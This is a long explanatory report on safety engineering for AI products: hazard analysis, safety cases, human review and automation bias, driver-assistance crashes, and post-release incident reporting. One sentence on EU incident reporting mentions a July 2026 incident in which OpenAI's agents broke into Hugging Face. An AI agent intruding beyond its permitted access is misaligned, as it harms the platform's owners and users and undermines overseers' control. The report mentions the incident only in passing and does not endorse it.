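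*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) uses STPA to study how doctors work with diagnostic software. The hazards it identifies include doctors relying on the software too much and rejecting it when it is right. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that carry out hazard analyses. One hazard it identifies is a report being emailed while the tool's own checks still show errors.

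STPA also takes a lot of time. Foote and colleagues met every month for a year, and each member spent several more hours on the analysis between meetings. The method doesn't produce probabilities, so a team can end up with hundreds of possible dangers and no ranking. Foote and colleagues dealt with this by setting aside 257 actions that existing checks would catch. STPA can also miss hazards whose causes the team leaves out of the analysis. Hagiwara and colleagues left out poor data and errors in the algorithm. A similar study of the nurse line could therefore miss the main hazard, which is that the assistant fails to recognise emergencies.

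There is little evidence on whether any of these methods reduces injuries. Foote and colleagues changed their procedures while the analysis was under way, so they couldn't measure its effect on errors. They also describe a comparison between an earlier FMEA of the same type of radiotherapy system and a year of reported safety events. Some of the original concerns had proved irrelevant, and the analysis had missed several failures that occurred. The insurer would do best to use STPA for the whole service, FMEA for the equipment around the model, and real calls to measure the miss rate.

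### Choosing safeguards

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they build in protection against it, and they rely on warnings and instructions only for what remains. MIL-STD-882E divides this order of preference into five levels.

| Safeguard, from most to least preferred | On the nurse line |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Employ enough nurses to answer every call at once, so that no ranking is necessary |
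| Change the design to reduce the risk | Connect anyone who mentions chest pain directly to a nurse |
| Add a protective feature | Ring everybody back within 30 minutes, whatever their rank |
| Add a warning device | Alert a nurse when a caller with a low rank rings again |
| Rely on signs, procedures and training | Teach nurses to question low ranks, and tell callers to ring an ambulance if they get worse |

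The order reflects how much each safeguard depends on people. A time limit still works when the nurse on duty at 4 a.m. is tired, while training may not. Suppose the limit halves the chance of harm after an uncorrected error. If nurses correct only 40 percent of errors, the number of callers seriously harmed falls from 1.2 a year to 0.6. Training would have to raise the correction rate from 40 to 70 percent, and keep it there, to achieve the same result.

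Under the standard, companies should avoid relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment for hazards that could kill or permanently disable someone, and no amount of training or warning can eliminate a hazard. A chatbot's disclaimer that it can make mistakes is only a warning, so it belongs in the last group in the standard's ranking of safety measures.

A safeguard can create a new hazard. Suppose a product lets anyone who says "chest pain" skip the queue. If too many people learn to say it just to avoid waiting, someone with a stroke will wait longer. Analysts therefore have to repeat the analysis after each change.

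### Accepting the risk that remains

The Department of Defense requires someone with the proper authority to accept the remaining risk before a system exposes anyone to it. For risks it rates Serious or High, a representative of the users must also agree. An insurer could have a nurse and a patient represent the users.

In Britain, many safety regulators ask for risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that a company may stop adding safeguards when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose that paying a nurse $100,000 a year to review low-ranked calls would raise the correction rate from 70 to 90 percent. The expected number of callers seriously harmed would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 a year, so each serious harm avoided would cost $250,000. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so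 the insurer would find it hard to call this cost disproportionate, even though the assistant is already safer than nurses alone.

### Building the safety case

The insurer now has to set out its reasoning so that others can challenge it. It can do this in a safety case, which starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each one with evidence and an argument. Many engineers draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. British nuclear regulation introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries later adopted them.

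The insurer's main claim might be that the assistant is acceptably safe for ranking calls from English-speaking adults when at least six nurses are on duty. It could support this by claiming that the assistant ranks no more than 3 percent of emergencies too low and that nurses correct at least half of those errors. If both supporting claims are true, and the chance of harm after an error is still 5 percent, the assistant will seriously harm no more than 1.5 callers in an average year, half as many as with nurses alone.

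Evidence supports a claim only if an argument connects the two, and Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety case for frontier AI for leaving out that argument. If the insurer tested the assistant on 500 emergency calls from the spring, it also has to explain why those calls resemble the ones it will get in a winter flu epidemic, when more callers are breathless and the queue is longer. If it can't, it should test the assistant again in winter or narrow the claim.

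The insurer also keeps a hazard log, which records each hazard, its safeguards and whether they work. When a nurse reports a new problem or the supplier updates the model, the insurer revises the log and checks whether the safety case is still valid.

### Are the numbers just guesses?

Critics say that probabilities for rare harms are guesses that look like measurements. The standards partly support this criticism. MIL-STD-882E warns that it is "difficult at best" to work out how likely a piece of software is to fail, and that this can't be worked out from past data. Khlaaf calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem. The experts and the language models also gave different scores to the same radiotherapy failures, which supports the critics' view.

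One response is to set the amount of testing without using a probability. MIL-STD-882E does this for software by combining the severity of the possible harm with how much control the software has. For a program that could contribute to a death, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and test it in depth if it acts by itself but leaves time for someone to intervene. They can skip analysing the design and code if the program only provides information and nobody needs to act on it to prevent an accident. The nurse-line assistant fits the stricter category better, even though a supplier might say that it only provides information, because its ranking determines who waits unless a nurse steps in.

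This avoids guessing, but reading a learned model's code reveals little about what it has learned. So for AI, the extra effort should go into the training data and tests with realistic cases.

Companies can also choose safeguards that work without a good estimate. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects such strategies, including making a system stronger than necessary, making it fail safely, and dividing it so that damage can't spread. For example, the nurse line could return to answering calls in the order they arrived whenever the assistant stopped working, which is sensible even if nobody knows how often that will happen.

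A rough number can also be good enough for a decision. The insurer doesn't know the exact chance of harm after an error, but the assistant remains the better choice unless that chance is at least two and a half times as high as assumed. Analysts should therefore publish a range and the point at which their conclusion would change. The criticism is strongest when a company reports a single figure, such as one in a million, for something it has never measured.

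### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

People who have to argue that a product is safe may look only for evidence that it is. For example, in 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The plane had a safety case, but in an official review published in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

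Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely approve a decision somebody has already made. They describe an objection from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, from the start of development until the product is retired. They think the criticism applies to cases that a company writes just before release to justify a finished model.

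That reply is only partly convincing. An early start gives engineers time to change the design, but the company still wants to sell the product. The Nimrod's problems also came from an assumption, and more paperwork would not have corrected it. Some AI researchers have proposed that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

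A company can get much of the benefit without a second document. The insurer could ask someone outside the product team to search for emergencies that the assistant ranked too low, and pay that person the same whether or not they find any. It could also write down before the test that it won't release the assistant if the miss rate is above 3 percent. If the rate turns out to be 4 percent, the team can't easily decide afterwards that 4 percent is acceptable.

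## Does human supervision prevent the harm?

Companies often name a human reviewer as the main safeguard against an AI system's mistakes. For example, a driver watches the road while the car steers, or a doctor approves a report that software drafted. In the nurse-line example, the assistant harmed twice as many callers when nurses corrected 40 percent of its errors instead of 70 percent. A company that relies on a reviewer therefore needs to know what share of the errors that person catches.

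### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a hospital buys software that drafts reports on chest X-rays, and a radiologist has to approve each one. To catch a tumour the software missed, she needs time to look at the image, and with 240 scans in an eight-hour shift she has two minutes for each. She needs to see the scan and the patient's history as well as the draft. She needs the skill to read the scan without help, and the authority to change the report without arguing with a manager who bought the software to save time. She also has to be paying attention when the software makes an error, which may happen once a week.

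If any one of these is missing, the error can get through. If each is present 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five are present only 59 percent of the time.

Automation bias makes a reviewer less likely to use the evidence she has. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms of it. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a radiologist reports a tumour because the software drew a box around a harmless shadow. In an error of omission, the radiologist overlooks a real tumour because the software drew no box.

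People are also worse at noticing things that rarely happen. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in 10 did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

If reviewers of AI behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of the software's errors as it improves. Suppose software makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases and the reviewer misses 16 percent of them, or 160. An improved version makes only 100 errors in the same number of cases, but the reviewer now misses 30 percent of them, or 30. Patients are still much safer, but a company that assumed the old miss rate would have expected only 16 missed errors.

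Finally, people lose skills they stop practising. A radiologist who has spent five years approving reports drafted by software may become worse at reading difficult scans, which are the ones where the software most needs correcting.

### Cars that still need a driver

A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so its operator has to make sure the car can handle whatever it meets. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver remains responsible and must be ready to take over at any moment. Engineers call this Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is also Level 2, despite its name. A Level 2 car can fail to recognise a parked truck and still meet its specification, because the driver is responsible for avoiding the truck. Waymo's robotaxi crash record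 is therefore no evidence of how safe Level 2 cars are.

The largest public analysis of how drivers supervise driver-assistance systems is NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The agency reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

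For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. At 70 mph a car covers about 156 metres in five seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at seven metres per second squared stops in about 117 metres, so many of these drivers had room to stop. But in 82 percent of the 135 incidents with usable data, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

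The drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks at the time, so the checks measured the wrong thing or too little of it. NHTSA found that Tesla combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with unusually permissive automation. When a driver tried to steer, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which discourages the small corrections that keep a driver involved. The rival systems that the agency tested let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control.

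These figures come only from crashes and leave out every case where a driver looked up and braked in time, so they show how supervision fails but not how often it does.

Drivers using Ford's BlueCruise had the same problem. BlueCruise lets people take their hands off the wheel on some highways and uses a camera to check that they are watching the road. The NTSB (2026) investigated two fatal crashes from early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered just before impact. The San Antonio driver had probably been looking at the car's navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, speeding, and probably using a phone. The NTSB attributed both drivers' inattention partly to overreliance on the automation, and found that Ford's monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual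 distraction and driver disengagement", according to Collision Repair Mag.

Drivers can also lack information, and even an attentive driver can do little with a last-second warning. In March 2026 NHTSA escalated an investigation of FSD that covers 3.2 million Teslas. According to Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters, the agency was concerned that the system did not detect when glare or dust was impairing its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before a crash.

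### Did Tesla's recall work?

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after NHTSA raised concerns, and updated their software. The update added an optional simpler way to switch Autopilot on and off, stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway, closer monitoring just after a driver switches the system on, a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings, and larger alerts on some models.

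By January 2026, 98.8 percent of the cars had received the update, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That rate does not measure whether drivers pay more attention.

Within months NHTSA had doubts about the remedy, and in April 2024 it opened an inquiry. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars, nine of them frontal. With the cabin camera covered, the agency's testers found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. The simpler switch was off by default on cars already on the road, and drivers could change the setting while driving.

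Twenty crashes can't show that the remedy failed, because nobody expected it to prevent every crash and the letter doesn't include mileage. The test is better evidence against one part of the remedy, but it covers only cars with an obscured camera. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update to measure its effect. A fair comparison would also have to account for differences in roads and drivers.

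### "Engaged" does not mean "caused"

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes for July, four of them fatal. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) covered a crash that killed a man in New Jersey. Later, in November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described redacted federal filings that listed one of the two systems as engaged.

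"Engaged" means only that the system was on at or shortly before the time of the crash. NHTSA's request to Tesla covered any crash in which the system was on at some point in the preceding 30 seconds, long enough for a car at 60 mph to travel half a mile. If a system had no effect on safety, drivers who used it for 40 percent of their miles would still have about 40 percent of their crashes with it on. A record number of crashes may also be the result of people driving more miles than ever before.

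When NHTSA examined the 956 earlier Tesla crashes in detail, it set many of them aside.

| NHTSA's assessment | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver accidentally overrode the steering | 111 | 0 |
| Crash involved the test version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
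| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Indeterminate | 131 | 4 |

The last three rows contain 15 of the 29 fatal crashes. The same share may not apply to the 2026 crashes, because the earlier group included unconfirmed allegations that Autopilot was on. But investigators needed video, vehicle logs and Tesla's accounts to classify the earlier crashes, and the public now has much less evidence. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were standing still in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons they had stopped, and the conclusions would differ depending on whether the cause was a fault, a driver's command or a traffic jam.

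On 19 June 2026, a Tesla in Katy, Texas, left a residential street at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police self-driving was on. The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirm that he had engaged FSD, but also that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. This makes it unlikely that the software chose the speed, but the findings don't establish why he pressed the pedal or whether he thought the car would still brake for him.

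The same caution applies to crashes involving Comma AI's $999 device, which attaches to the windscreen of an ordinary car and takes over much of its steering and speed control. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles killed three people and injured 11 others. The device was "powered on or engaged" in each crash, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths*. In some of them, it may therefore have been on without controlling the car.

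Comma's software is open source, and at least one of the two fatal crashes may have involved a modified version. That crash appears to be the one in Louisiana in February 2026, when a Toyota hit an empty police car parked in a lane with its lights flashing, killing two of the Toyota's passengers. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026), in *第三方后装智驾闯大祸*, also notes that Comma's website warns of reduced performance around stationary vehicles in the same lane. If the investigation confirms that the system failed to detect the police car, then Comma knew of the hazard and relied on a warning and an attentive driver to prevent harm. Comma can also foresee that users will modify its software, since it publishes the code.

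### Clinicians given wrong advice

Medical experiments can isolate the effect of bad advice because researchers decide when the advice is wrong. The clearest example is a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

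| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the damage, because correct suggestions will have raised the scores in the first column. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a real product, though rarer errors might be harder to catch.

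*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals made decisions with and without AI advice. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they had been without AI.

Real patients have also been affected. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases and gave patients unnecessary drugs in 10 percent, including blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

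Training doctors to use AI may not solve this. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half saw language model recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six written cases. They scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for doctors who saw recommendations without errors. In a real consultation, unlike a written case, a doctor can examine the patient and ask more questions, but that doesn't necessarily prevent overreliance on AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study in which AI made suggestions while doctors talked to simulated patients, also found signs of it.

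### Do doctors lose their skills?

The best-known evidence that doctors might lose skill by relying on AI is a study of colonoscopies in Poland, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four centres had started using AI software that highlights possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

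Before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without the software, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If loss of skill explained the whole fall, then in about one in 17 patients, doctors would have missed adenomas that they would previously have found.

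But nobody randomly assigned patients to the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier, and statistical adjustment can't correct for unrecorded differences. Only 19 doctors took part, all of them experienced, so the result may not apply to trainees. The effect on trainees could be smaller, because they have less skill to lose, or larger, because they may never develop the skill. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the software was off, which would be easier to reverse.

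A randomised trial could settle much of this by giving some doctors regular sessions without the software and testing all the doctors later. Until then, a hospital has good reason to test its doctors without the software from time to time, especially if it expects them to keep working when the software fails.

### What makes supervision better

Monitoring drivers' eyes instead of their hands is an improvement, but the BlueCruise crashes show that it isn't enough if the camera ignores repeated short glances away from the road or can't tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* lists the board's 2026 recommendations, which would require monitors to detect both behaviors and to warn drivers in more than one way, such as with a sound and a message.

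Drivers adapt to reminders, though. A 2024 IIHS study followed 14 people who used Autopilot for a month, driving more than 12,000 miles in total with it on. They learned to respond to reminders sooner, so fewer warnings escalated, but they also spent more time looking away and doing other things. A company that counted only escalated warnings would have wrongly concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

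Reviewers who don't have to act within seconds can record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who answered first took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The method is therefore useful when reviewers can recognise the AI's errors, but harmful when the AI is more accurate than they are.

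In a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, showing people the software's confidence scores helped them decide when to trust its income predictions but didn't make their decisions more accurate. People can correct an uncertain prediction only if they have information the software lacks. Explanations are no more dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews evidence suggesting that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

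Limiting workload gives reviewers time to check, but its benefit is harder to establish. Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice. In 7 percent of cases, the experts abandoned an initially correct answer after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the experts rely more on the wrong advice when they occurred.

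Reviewers need practice at catching rare errors. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of images with many targets, followed by feedback, helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. A hospital could apply this by mixing known errors into the radiologist's queue and telling her afterwards which ones she missed, provided that no planted error can reach a patient's record. The hospital could then use a measured catch rate in its safety case instead of an assumed one.

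### When people overrule a better system

People supervising an AI system also replace some of its right answers with wrong ones. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

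That trial doesn't show that the model could replace a doctor, because it used prepared summaries and the model didn't have to get the facts from a frightened patient. But the pattern is common. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

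A company therefore has to count the correct answers a reviewer overrules as well as the errors the reviewer corrects. Suppose software is right in 9,700 of 10,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 180 of its 300 errors (60 percent) but also overrules 194 of its correct answers (2 percent). The number of errors rises from 300 to 314, but a company that counted only the 180 corrections might conclude that the review had helped.

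The total can still be worth accepting if the errors she corrects would have killed people and the ones she introduces only waste time. Designers can make this more likely by limiting what a reviewer may change. On the nurse line, nurses can move a call up the list but not down. A nurse who wrongly overrules the assistant therefore makes other callers wait a little longer, but can't send someone having a heart attack to the bottom of the queue.

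## How are dangers found and fixed after release?

A hospital can measure how many of its software's errors the radiologists catch, but that share may change over time, with a new version of the software, or with different patients. Results from tests before release can become outdated in the same way, so a company has to keep looking for dangers while people use the product.

### Rare harms, drift and updates

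Some dangers are too rare for an affordable test to find. Suppose the company behind the medicines assistant checks 10,000 answers before release and finds no dangerous doses. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. With 40 million dosing questions a year, that would mean 12,000 dangerous answers.

The conditions in which an assistant is used also change after release. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift from concept drift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, as when a flu epidemic brings the assistant many more questions about toddlers. In concept drift, the relationship between the input and the right answer changes. For example, if a manufacturer doubles the strength of a syrup, the amount that was correct last year is now an overdose.

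A company can detect covariate shift by comparing this month's questions with the ones it tested, even if it never learns what happened to users. This doesn't reveal concept drift, because the questions stay the same. To detect that, the company has to recheck the answers or follow what happens to users, which is slow. If the nurse-line assistant's miss rate doubled from 2 to 4 percent, the insurer would expect 20 misses instead of 10 among 500 confirmed emergencies. If the rate were still 2 percent, 20 or more misses would happen by chance only about once in 300 times. That would be good evidence of a problem, but it takes three months to collect 500 confirmed emergencies.

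Providers also change their products. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, so a business that tested it could have been using a model that behaved quite differently a few months later. To control updates, a company needs to record which version produced each output and keep the old version ready to restore. It also needs to repeat all its safety tests after a change, because a new component can alter how an old one behaves.

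Many companies release an update to a small share of users first. This limits the damage from a common fault but may not reveal a rare one. If 1 percent of the medicines assistant's users got an update, they would ask about 7,700 dosing questions a week. A fault that affected one answer in 100,000 would appear about once every three months, and somebody would still have to notice it.

### From a signal to a checked repair

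An investigation starts with a sign that something may be wrong, such as a complaint, an injury, an unusual pattern in the logs or a bad answer in a random sample. The company reconstructs what the system received and did, and searches its records for similar cases, since the person who complained is rarely the only one affected. While it looks for the cause, it can restrict the product or return to an earlier version.

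After correcting the fault, the company has to check that the correction worked. It can replay the original cases and variations on them, then watch what happens in use. The rule of three helps to decide how long to watch. If a fault caused one incident a month on average, an unchanged product would still have about a 37 percent chance of going one month without an incident, and about a 5 percent chance of going three. Two weeks without an incident could therefore just be luck.

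The check should also count every case of the dangerous behaviour, whatever its cause. If the medicines assistant gave overdoses because it misread a unit, and engineers looked only for misread units, they would miss overdoses with other causes.

### Who has to report, and who can read it

Companies see most signs of danger first, and they have commercial reasons not to disclose them. Regulators get some of this information through mandatory reports, while journalists and volunteers collect what becomes public.

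| Channel | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash reports for automated driving | Manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names | A crash above a set level of harm or damage, if the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds | Five days for serious crashes; the 15th of the next month for others | Anyone, with redactions |
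| US medical device reports | Manufacturers, importers, and facilities such as hospitals | A death or serious injury that a device may have contributed to, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurred | For manufacturers, usually 30 days, or five if urgent action is necessary | Anyone, with redactions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | A serious incident | Usually 15 days, or 10 after a death | Regulators |
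| Press-based databases | Nobody | An editor or volunteer finds a published account | None | Usually anyone |

In the United States, a company must report an alleged crash even if it hasn't verified the facts, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), which set out the rules in May. For a driverless car, serious crashes include any that kill someone, send anyone to hospital, set off an airbag, require a tow truck, or involve hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The rules cover only crashes; NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

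NHTSA also declined to require mileage. The agency describes the reports as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. The reports are a reasonable way to find defects, but companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was within its operating conditions. Outsiders need these details to tell whether an update caused a series of crashes.

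Better monitoring can make a company look worse. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a manufacturer whose cars automatically send it crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on owners to call.

In Europe, Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national regulators. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says the reports should help regulators identify harmful patterns early. The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version. The reporting duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says this law postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest. Since Article 73 covers only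 high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect until then.

Under the Act, providers must report an incident once they have established a causal link between it and their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A company that doubts its system contributed to an incident therefore has more discretion not to report it than a robotaxi operator in the United States has.

A general chatbot may not count as a high-risk system, but Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for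 sharing AI models, but may not cover future incidents.

Databases built from press reports can include events that no law requires anyone to report. They are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, but their counts are not rates, and they depend on how much the press covers each product. Suppose one product kills ten people and newspapers cover half of the deaths, while another kills 40 and newspapers cover one in 20. A database would list five deaths for the first product and two for the second. Even with complete coverage, calculating a rate would require knowing how much people used each product.

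What counts as one entry also varies. The Machine Record (2026), a public register of incidents involving commercial robots, has a single entry on a federal query into Waymo cars that drove past school buses. The entry cites three news reports and dates the incident to 6 November 2026, when the regulator opened its query. The cars had passed the buses many times, starting more than a year earlier. Someone who counted entries by month would record one incident in November 2026 and miss the earlier ones.

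### What 943 medical device reports can show

American medical device reports should be better evidence, because the law requires them and the FDA has collected them for decades. Babic and colleagues examined the reports linked to AI devices in the FDA's MAUDE database. Their data covered 823 devices cleared through the 510(k) route and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

The reports classed 857 of the events (91 percent) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. For devices without AI, 77 percent of events were malfunctions. A bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of the AI reports and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor for 275, together nearly two thirds of the total. Babic and colleagues caution that these products aren't necessarily bad, since their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

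Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor. One woman reported her husband's death, which the company later learned was unrelated to the device. In the other case, a man reported the death of his wife, who had many health complications, and nothing indicated that the monitor was involved. So the database appears to record two deaths from AI devices, but it contains no evidence that an AI device caused any death.

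Other classifications are misleading too. A patient got a negative result from HeartFlow's heart analysis, later developed serious chest pain, and needed an urgent procedure. The report listed an injury, but the company concluded that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. A glucose monitor "malfunction" involved an expired test strip. Whether the analyst or the algorithm made the error may matter less to a hospital than to the manufacturer, because a wrong result endangers the patient either way.

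Much of the information that would help investigators is missing. None of the 943 reports included the event's location. About 32 percent lacked its date, compared with 22 percent for medical devices generally, and 30 percent lacked the reporter's occupation, compared with 13 percent. Without locations, nobody can check whether a device fails more often in one hospital, as one would expect if that hospital's patients differ from those in the training data.

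A larger problem is that, even if every form were complete, the number of reports wouldn't be enough to work out how often a device causes harm, because it also depends on how often people use the device and how often someone notices and reports the harm. Ten reports could mean that a device harmed one patient in 100,000, if doctors used it a million times and reported every case, or one patient in ten, if they used it 10,000 times and reported only one case in 100.

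For this reason, MAUDE can't show whether AI devices are safe or dangerous, but it can reveal particular hazards. A platform for remotely monitoring patients' hearts had only two reports, but they are a better reason to investigate than a hundred about expired strips, because in both cases an emergency alert had failed to reach the right people.

Some errors will never appear in reports about individual patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that assigns each of 100 patients an 80 percent chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. No single prediction is clearly wrong, since one in five patients with an 80 percent chance should turn out healthy. The fault becomes obvious only when someone compares all the predictions with the diagnoses. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless, and nobody is required to report this.

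The researchers propose that manufacturers report quarterly on changes to a device's training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use it, and that its performance be checked in different groups of patients. This would address drift much better than waiting for injuries. But a manufacturer can report only what it knows, so hospitals would have to share diagnoses and outcomes with it. The proposal would also add work for companies whose products have no problems, and nobody has yet shown that it would find faults sooner.

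### Waymo's recall over school buses

A Waymo software release in August 2025 changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car could drive on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that the old feature became dangerous only in combination with the new predictions.

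| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo's monitoring picks up |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A company safety committee approves an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
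| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo finished the update eight weeks after the first known case. It owns the cars and can change their software remotely, so it didn't have to persuade thousands of owners to visit a garage. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but reported no collisions.

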